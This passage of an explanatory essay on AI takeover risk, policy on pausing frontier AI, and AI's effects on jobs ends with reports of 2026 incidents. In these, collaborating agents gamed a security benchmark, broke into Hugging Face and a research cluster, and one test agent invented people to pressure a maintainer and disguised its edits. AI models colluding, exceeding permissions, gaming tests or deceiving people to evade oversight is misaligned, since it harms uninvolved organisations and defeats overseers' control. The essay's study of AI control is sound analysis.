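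So anyone who dismisses takeover needs an argument about takeover itself. LeCun's is about what machines would want, and Narayanan and Kapoor's is about safeguards. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) rightly re-examines each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. But it reads *AI 2027* as saying that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. *AI 2027* claims only that strong AGI is more likely than not by then. Even a successful argument against near-certainty would not rule out a 10 or 20 percent chance of takeover.

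### Whether one worry crowds out another

Two beliefs can be consistent even if discussing one draws attention away from the other. Critics have argued for years that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. If they are right, warning about takeover may harm workers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 3,000 people from Britain and the United States in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the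 New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

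One result does fit the critics' theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, though the experiments could have missed a small one.

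The experiments measured opinions right after a few minutes of reading, so they could not show how foundations divide their grants or which issues legislators have time for. Narayanan distinguishes distraction among individuals from distraction among the groups that lobby on policy, and he has concluded that neither has happened. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying he "was wrong about the distraction argument". Narayanan had changed his mind more than a year before the study came out, partly because AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had benefited from each other's efforts even though they did not want to work together.

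One reader replied to Mowshowitz that Hoes and Gilardi had not tested the opposite effect, in which concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction. Their article also does not report whether good news about AI at work makes people less worried about takeover, which would matter more for Huang's combination of views.

Campaigners may engage more of the public by starting with jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about more immediate harms, such as disruption to jobs. But someone who joins a campaign to protect jobs may want quite different laws from someone who fears a takeover.

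Mowshowitz thinks worries rarely conflict unless their remedies conflict. Someone who fears that a few companies will gain too much power may want capable AI in as many hands as possible, while someone who fears misaligned AI may want very few such systems to exist.

### Where policy pulls apart

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that some remedies conflict, and in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay they doubt that compromise can resolve the conflict. They expect a free press, expert regulators and early-warning systems to help whichever worldview is right. They also favour openly released models, wide access to AI for defenders and several competing regulators, though they acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would adopt these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

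The sharpest conflict in 2026 has been over deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, known as pacing the frontier. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" this development because of recursive self-improvement. Employees of the leading companies then signed a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), listed 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Altman called the statement "very important", according to the reporters' notes in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

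In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress and outside review of Anthropic's systems, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The investment firm Invesco, in its commentary *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, doubts that the laboratories are serious. Not all supporters of pacing are pessimists. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports it as a route to faster progress, on the principle that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

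The slower someone expects adoption to be, the less harm they should expect from a pause in AI development. If firms need decades to absorb what AI can already do, a year without better models would set most of them back little. A bank that has not built a reliable chatbot with this year's models is not held back by the lack of next year's. Invesco similarly expects existing models to become cheaper and more widely used even if progress at the frontier slows. A pause could still delay discoveries in fields such as mathematics, and some of the inventions it postponed would have mattered decades from now. But Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about work is, if anything, a reason to think that a pause would do workers little harm.

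Workers might even gain from slower development of frontier AI. The Mint columnist thinks companies can make money sooner by replacing jobs than by redesigning work so that employees can do more, which takes time and thought. A slowdown might allow that time. But it might also hurt workers, because laboratories that have spent enormous sums on training need revenue quickly and could push the products that replace people.

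Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to strong restrictions is political. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these things an intervention does, the more justification they demand. An emergency order to halt training would do all three, while a pause that Congress voted for would not bypass normal lawmaking. A voluntary pause would involve no government restriction. They rate voluntary testing before release as low in extraordinariness, and regard American export controls on chips as modest.

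They also point out that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If a few American companies paused alone, their rivals could soon catch up, so a longer pause would need wide agreement.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a paper's model, called "Racing to Ruin", that explains why such agreement is hard. Two firms compete, and the further each develops its technology, the greater the chance of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. Suppose getting ahead is worth 8 to a firm and costs its rival 8, and each firm that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 100. A firm that races alone gains 8 and loses 5 in added risk, so it comes out 3 ahead, while its rival loses 13. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses 10. Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, but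 both would be better off if neither raced. According to the newsletter, the paper concludes that firms can avoid this outcome if they can see enough of each other's progress and regard each other as trustworthy and rational. The transparency and audits in the joint statement would help firms see each other's progress.

The two sides have moved closer on one possible rule. Responding to Anthropic's September chart of how much research Claude leads, Narayanan wrote that he saw no sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He thinks the continuing need for people in the process helps keep AI under control. But he said this control could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop of self-improvement without people, which he considers a better target for regulation than limits on computing power.

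Lifland's group wants a halt before anyone builds a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is nearly the same point in development. If Narayanan is right that no one is close to it, a ban on closing the loop would restrict companies very little for years. The ban would be hard to define, because a laboratory could keep one employee in the loop to approve whatever the AI proposed.

### Choosing while unsure

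Policymakers have to act before they know which worldview is right. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, and avoiding restrictions on freedom that people with other values could reasonably reject. For AI, they reject the common method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the policy with the best total. Insurers can price car insurance because there have been millions of accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck, but AI takeover has neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. The harms of restricting AI are just as uncertain.

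These principles justify most of the shared list, but they do not settle whether to impose a pause. If *AI 2027* is roughly right, failing to pause could be disastrous, but if AI is a normal technology, a compulsory pause would restrict people for no good reason. People can also reasonably object to a company exposing them to a danger without their consent, so respect for differing values is not always a reason to leave developers alone.

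Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, puts the burden of proof on those who say AI will be unlike any earlier technology. He writes that they may turn out to be right, but he is not betting on it. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but precautions depend on the stakes as well as the odds. An airline may ground an aircraft without proof that its engine is faulty. The title of *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of an AI doomsday, sums up the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

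Whether a pause in AI development is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of takeover, as well as on whether strong AGI is near. As a rough example, suppose a one-year pause would do 1 unit of harm and a takeover would do 1,000. Suppose also that if strong AGI is near, the chance of takeover is 20 percent, and a pause would reduce it to 15 percent. The pause would then prevent 50 units of expected harm if strong AGI is near, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 2 percent. If the pause would reduce the risk only to 19.9 percent, it would prevent just 1 unit, and would only break even if strong AGI were certainly near. A pause could also increase the risk if it let a less careful rival take the lead. People who disagree about whether strong AGI is near may therefore learn more by asking whether a pause would work.

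Governments can also prepare for a pause without pausing yet. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for keeping many responses possible. It assumes a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, and that nobody knows what its benefits and dangers will be or how best to handle them. Ohm reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that any preparation for superintelligence today would aim at the wrong targets. That may be true of detailed safety rules, but auditors, reporting requirements and trained officials would help against many different dangers.

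Such an option is valuable only if governments can use it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their project HAL, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system, and they are working with the *AI 2027* group on measures that would show which future is approaching. They have also said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, but the dangerous period might already have begun by then. A government that waited for that sign before hiring auditors or drafting a law would start preparing too late.

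## Whether human work stays necessary as AI improves

Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to last for decades. One common argument for this view is that AI speeds up only part of a job, so the part left to people limits how fast the whole job can go.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a consultant takes 10 hours to write a report, and AI learns to do 80 percent of the work ten times faster. Those 8 hours shrink to 48 minutes. In the other 2 hours she talks to the client and decides what to recommend, and these take as long as before. The report now takes 2.8 hours, so she works about 3.6 times faster:

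*speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + AI share ÷ AI speed) = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6*

Even with an infinitely fast AI the report would still take 2 hours, so she could never work more than five times faster.

Her time can become more valuable as a result. If a report sells for $1,000, she used to earn $100 an hour and now earns about $357. The price would have to fall below $280 before she earned less than $100 an hour. But as with the bookkeeper, her firm will need fewer consultants unless clients want more of her work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. AI could similarly augment one consultant while eliminating the jobs of three others.

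The limit rises steeply as AI learns more of the job.

| Share of the work AI can do | Speed-up if AI works 10 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90 percent | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100 percent | 10 times | None |

As AI's share of a job grows from 80 to 99 percent, each remaining hour of human work produces more, but at 100 percent the job no longer needs a person. Few occupations have been fully automated. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) that of 270 jobs in the 1950 American census, automation has eliminated only one, elevator operator. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because a new technology made the service obsolete.

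AI would make the people who work with it more productive whether it stalled at doing 80 percent of their job or was on its way to doing all of it. Augmentation today therefore does not establish how strong AGI would affect workers, since strong AGI could by definition do the remaining 20 percent too.

It is hard to measure how much of a job AI can already do. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives AI models tasks from 44 occupations, which take professionals seven hours on average, and experts compare the results with human work. Tawil reports that the experts preferred the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, or called it a tie, 83 percent of the time. But other experts had already defined each task, and the judges checked the results, so the benchmark mostly leaves out deciding what needs doing and making sure the result is right, which fill much of a working day.

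An AI agent can also score well on average and still be unreliable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares two agents that are both 70 percent accurate. One always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company can hand those tasks over to it. The other may fail at any task, so someone has to check everything it does. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

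### Reasons work might outlast strong AGI

People might keep working even if AI could do everything better. The main reason economists give is comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to a worse worker if the better one has something more valuable to do. The economics writer Noah Smith applies this to AI in Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* He argues that as long as limits on something such as computing power or energy keep AI scarce, it will go to its most valuable uses, and people will do the rest for good pay.

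Suppose an hour of AI time earns $1,000 designing drugs, and AI does bookkeeping 20 times faster than a person. An hour of human bookkeeping then frees three minutes of AI time, worth $50, so an employer could pay a bookkeeper up to $50 an hour. But if companies built so many chips that an extra hour of AI time cost only $2, the same hour of human work would be worth 10 cents, which is too little to live on, even though the bookkeeper would still have a comparative advantage.

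So comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a living wage. Wages would depend on whether demand for AI kept growing faster than the supply of chips and electricity. Technology companies are trying hard to expand that supply, and Tawil notes that the largest are funding data centres that will use more power than Los Angeles. Smith notes that a government limit on the energy AI may use could also keep AI scarce, in which case high human wages would depend partly on policy.

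Customers may also prefer human workers. Someone in grief may want a human therapist even if an AI gives equally good advice, and many defendants would object to an AI judge. But hardly anyone cares who processed their insurance claim. The jobs where customers will pay for a person would have to absorb everyone from other jobs, and an accountant who is laid off may not make a good therapist. If wages elsewhere had collapsed, most potential customers would also have less to spend on services provided by people.

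The law may require a person to take responsibility. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four AI models score 2,087 work activities by how well AI could do them and how much harm a mistake could cause. Their automation index runs from 0 to 1. The formula caps it at 0.3 if a mistake could lead to a serious lawsuit and sets it to zero if a mistake could injure or kill someone. High-stakes care work therefore scores as safe from automation, but this is no evidence for the limit because the formula assumes it. On the activities where the models disagreed most, specialists in management, law and ethics rated the risk 0.35 points higher than the models did, on a five-point scale. People in such roles may therefore be slower to hand work over than a technical forecast would suggest.

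But taking responsibility does not require much labour. One lawyer could sign for the work of a thousand AI systems, so a rule requiring her signature would save only one job. Legislators could also make the company liable, as they already do for faulty products, and companies with cheaper foreign rivals would press them to do so.

All of these reasons assume that people stay in control, an assumption Mowshowitz calls "magic". Comparative advantage keeps people in work only if AI, or whoever owns it, buys their labour instead of taking the land and energy they need. Legal protections last only as long as people can enforce them.

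### Software engineers

Programming is a good place to look for a bottleneck, because AI is unusually good at it and few regulations slow its use. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineers' work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and testing, delivering and maintaining the product. They think AI has reduced the work of writing code but left almost as much work in the other two layers as before. Coding was only part of the job even before AI. A 2019 paper they cite found that estimates of the share of time developers spend on it ranged from 9 to 61 percent.

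Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With AI agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30 percent more releases. The bottleneck formula gives a similar result. Narayanan thinks coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the work. If so, doing them eight times faster would make the whole job 1.4 times as fast, and doing them instantly would make it 1.5 times as fast. MIT Sloan reports that coding activity rose by up to 180 percent in research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), apparently the same study, but that downloads did not rise to match. Users may therefore have gained little from the extra releases.

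Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect better AI to compress the outer layers. They argue that once AI can make a certain decision, every competitor can use AI to make it equally well, so engineers move on to harder decisions that still give their firm an advantage. They expect this to continue indefinitely because software keeps getting more complex. They also argue that a team must understand its product well enough to be accountable for it.

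Some of the evidence that human work will stay necessary describes weaknesses that AI may outgrow. One argument is that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to release critical software they haven't fully tested and understood. In a dataset of coding sessions that open-source developers volunteered, the developers kept only 44 percent of the code their agents wrote. Code from barely supervised agents introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code by people alone. More capable models could improve both figures. Strong AGI would also be as good as any engineer at the harder decisions, so engineers would have no more difficult work to move on to.

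Accountability would then be the main reason to keep people, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a choice. They say society can use law and professional norms to keep people answerable even if the technical barriers disappear. They also address the objection that paying people to supervise AI will prove too expensive. They think stories about a careless company whose agent deleted its database spread because such carelessness is unusual, but they admit that nobody has good data on how often firms leave AI unsupervised on important tasks. It is therefore too early to know whether cost will lead firms to give up supervision.

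They make a stronger case that AI has not caused mass layoffs. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. When the accounting software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with it. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

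New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers who had lost their jobs. Some companies may have left the box blank to avoid attention. But 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because people react better to that than to financial problems. Public statements therefore probably exaggerate how many people AI has replaced.

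Companies can also shrink without firing anyone, by hiring less. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave about 9 percent fewer jobs. The estimate omits self-employed engineers, so the true loss may be smaller. This is far from mass replacement, but it matters to a student choosing a career.

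Whether the loss grows depends partly on how much more software people want. Farm machinery cut farm employment because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think cheaper software may therefore increase the demand for engineers. The writer Cal Newport interviewed small-business owners and found that they used AI to build rough tools that simplified their own operations. Many of those firms would probably never have hired a programmer, so the tools meet a demand for software that would otherwise have gone unmet. But the owners built the tools themselves, so demand for software can grow without creating more software jobs.

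### Radiologists and translators

In a famous failed prediction of replacement, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because within five years AI would obviously outperform them. Ten years later, according to Narayanan's keynote, radiologists have taken up AI enthusiastically and there are more of them than before, partly because faster and cheaper work has increased demand.

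In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan adds that the profession's projected growth does not seem to come from anything radiologists are known to do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, trust, habit and law may be protecting radiologists, and that protection could survive further progress in AI. But radiologists also talk to other doctors and carry out procedures. If they keep their jobs because AI can't yet do those things, those tasks are an ordinary bottleneck, which strong AGI would remove. Employment figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

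Translators are a harder case for anyone who expects quick replacement, because their job is much closer to a single task. Narayanan says AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable. He thinks this is partly because there is no limit to how much people could want translated. The remaining gap in quality also matters, because a hospital that needs a consent form in Vietnamese has to know that the translation is right. Someone who can check it is still useful even if AI does 95 percent of the work.

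### Young workers

The clearest sign that AI may be replacing people comes from those who have just started work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI.

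They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Older workers had no comparable gap. Young people already in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave them than before, so the gap came from reduced hiring.

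The study also links the decline to the way people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupation and by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. More collaborative use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but it was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49. AI may be automating beginners' work while helping their managers do theirs.

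Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate knows. Experienced workers also know things they learned by doing the job, such as which client will accept a late delivery. If this knowledge is what protects their jobs, that protection depends on AI staying poor at learning from experience. AI might get better at this, and strong AGI would by definition be good at it.

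The three economists do not claim that AI caused the gap, and others have proposed different causes. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that the cause is remote work. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effects separately, much greater exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated the two together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

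Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, according to the Harvard economist David Deming in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. This timing supports the view that AI did not start the decline. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Federal Reserve also attributed rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work, not AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. Deming's title suggests that both causes could have acted in sequence, with remote work splitting junior jobs into tasks that a machine could then take over.

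Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested this explanation with their own data. Before any adjustment, young people's employment had grown about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Adjusting for remote work reduced the difference to 15 points. The two teams may disagree because they measure different things. Brynjolfsson's team has payroll records and workers' ages, whereas Lambert and Schindler have online career profiles and a code for each role's seniority.

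Adjusting for education changes the gap more than adjusting for remote work does. Jobs exposed to AI employ many graduates, and accounting for this halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together leaves a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. It is unclear whether adjusting for education makes the estimate more accurate. It does if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies, but if AI replaces exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

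Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the findings. The Stanford team credits them with suggesting that interest rates might be a cause, but adjusting for interest rates alone hardly changes the gap. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) makes a stronger objection, that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* adds that graduates were losing ground before many firms used AI. Only 3.7 percent of firms reported using it in September 2023.

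These objections make AI an unlikely cause of the first part of the decline, but they explain the later part less well. By the Stanford measure, the shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, but they had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022. If the gap came only from the end of that boom, it should have stopped growing then.

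The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources show similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, which is consistent with either cause. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody yet knows by how much.

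### What would count as replacement or augmentation

Some commonly cited evidence doesn't show whether human work will stay necessary. Output per worker would rise either way, at least until people were no longer needed at all. The share of code that AI writes covers only the middle layer of an engineer's job, and executives' explanations for layoffs are unreliable.

| What to observe | Would suggest augmentation | Would suggest replacement |
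|---|---|---|
| Finished products compared with the raw work AI does | Software releases keep lagging far behind lines of code | Releases catch up without extra staff |
| AI working alone compared with AI and a skilled person | The person still improves the result | The person adds nothing |
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | Their employment and pay keep pace with other workers' | Both fall behind, as young people's employment has |
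| Young people at otherwise similar firms | Hiring holds up where firms use AI heavily | Hiring falls most where firms use AI to automate |
| Jobs after a law stops requiring a human | Firms keep the people | Firms let them go |

Comparing AI alone with AI and a person working together is the most direct test of whether AI can do the part of the job still left to people. The comparison would have to cover a whole project, including the choice of what to do, and run for months to catch rare but serious failures. More releases would be a sign that AI is replacing people only if quality held up, since a company can always release more by checking less.

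Comparing similar firms would help settle the dispute about young workers. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for detailed data on how workplaces use AI, to separate AI's effects from those of remote work. Even with such data, firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. A fast-growing firm might buy more AI and hire more people, which would make AI look better for jobs than it is.

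Wider replacement of workers by AI may show up first in the employment of experienced workers. If their employment began to lag in occupations exposed to AI while holding up elsewhere, neither a recession nor a shortage of entry-level training would easily explain it. AI would probably have begun to learn skills that people could previously gain only through years on the job.

A change in the law would test whether employers keep people because they need them or only because the law requires it. Suppose some states allowed AI to approve routine prescriptions without a pharmacist. If pharmacies there kept as many pharmacists as pharmacies in other states, the pharmacists would be doing something AI could not do, or something customers valued. If most of them lost their jobs within a few years, the law had been preserving the work, and pharmacists' jobs in other states would depend on legislators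 there not making the same change.

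## Whether people can control AI that is not reliably aligned

The arguments that human work will last assume that people stay in charge. How seriously to take AI takeover depends much more on whether that assumption is right than on the future of jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to stay misaligned, as does *AI 2027*, so people will depend heavily on AI control, meaning safeguards outside the AI system. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the most capable systems of the 2030s will try to take power. Her estimate of takeover is 0.5 percent if she gives the safeguards a 99 percent chance of stopping them, but 20 percent, or 40 times as high, if she gives them a 60 percent chance. Learning that translators will keep their jobs until 2030 would hardly change either estimate.

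Several incidents in the summer of 2026 gave both sides better evidence about control than they had before.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each task, an AI agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the models without most of the safeguards that protect its customers, to see what they could do, but each agent was to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

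Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at the company reconstructing what happened. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

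The trouble began with tasks that were impossible or seemed impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had also read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

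The agents also divided up the work. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn from the result. Some refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for other systems. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, 2026) describes the breach as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish.

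OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, during training, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. When a related fault took down an internal service in early July, the people responding did not know how significant those messages were, and testing soon resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI started the decisive investigation on 19 July, by which time agents had also taken over one of the company's research clusters. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

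The incident counts as loss of control because OpenAI could not promptly stop activity it had not noticed. It was far from a takeover, since the agents stopped when staff shut them down.

### The test at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later the same month. Its researchers ran 122 tests in which agents from seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. To find the limit of the models' abilities, they allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the tests took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

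In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the behaviour began, and found no resulting harm.

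Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, apparently in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left online. AISI also does not know to what extent the agents believed the situation was a fictional exercise.

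No agent broke out of AISI's test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, but in others agents had everything they needed and still went outside the task. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. Human vigilance is a weak defence if AI keeps getting better at persuasion.

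The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a five-level warning scale for loss of control, starting at 0 for normal operation. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines that level as isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem.

### Misalignment or carelessness

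Most AI safety researchers see the incidents as a failure of alignment that will get worse as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI's own analysis partly supports this view. Elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and training rewarded some of the cheating. If training rewards rule-breaking whenever it works, a more capable model will find more ways to break the rules for reward, and it may learn to do so less visibly.

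The break-in also bears on LeCun's argument that machines would have no drive to dominate. The agents needed no such drive to collect access and credentials, which seemed useful for passing a test. Some neglected their own tasks to gather things that might help the group. Some also accepted the end of their own runs when it would give the others information, according to War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence. This suggests that AI systems can seek power as a means to an end even when they put little value on their own survival.

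Some writers think such descriptions make software sound too human. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. These writers may well be right, but AI systems could take over without volition in that sense if they pursued an unwanted goal effectively and people could not stop them. The two sceptics themselves think the incident gives cause for concern.

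Many security specialists instead blame the company for negligently omitting basic precautions, and see no new milestone in what AI can do. There is considerable evidence for this view too. OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both emphasise the signs that OpenAI missed.

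A hundredfold reduction would have left about 7 attackers instead of 700, and perhaps none, since the agents recruited one another. But carelessness explains only part of what happened. OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain the agents, and they got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Some security specialists also don't think that containing such systems is routine. Luta Security, a consultancy, compares today's laboratories to people who handled radium before anyone knew how to contain it. The security expert Bruce Schneier is more pessimistic. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he calls attempts at control futile and wants policy to turn to defence.

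These explanations are compatible, and OpenAI accepts both. An AI system can be misaligned and its developer's safeguards can also be too weak. The developer can fix those safeguards quickly, but future systems may be better at getting around them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's revised position

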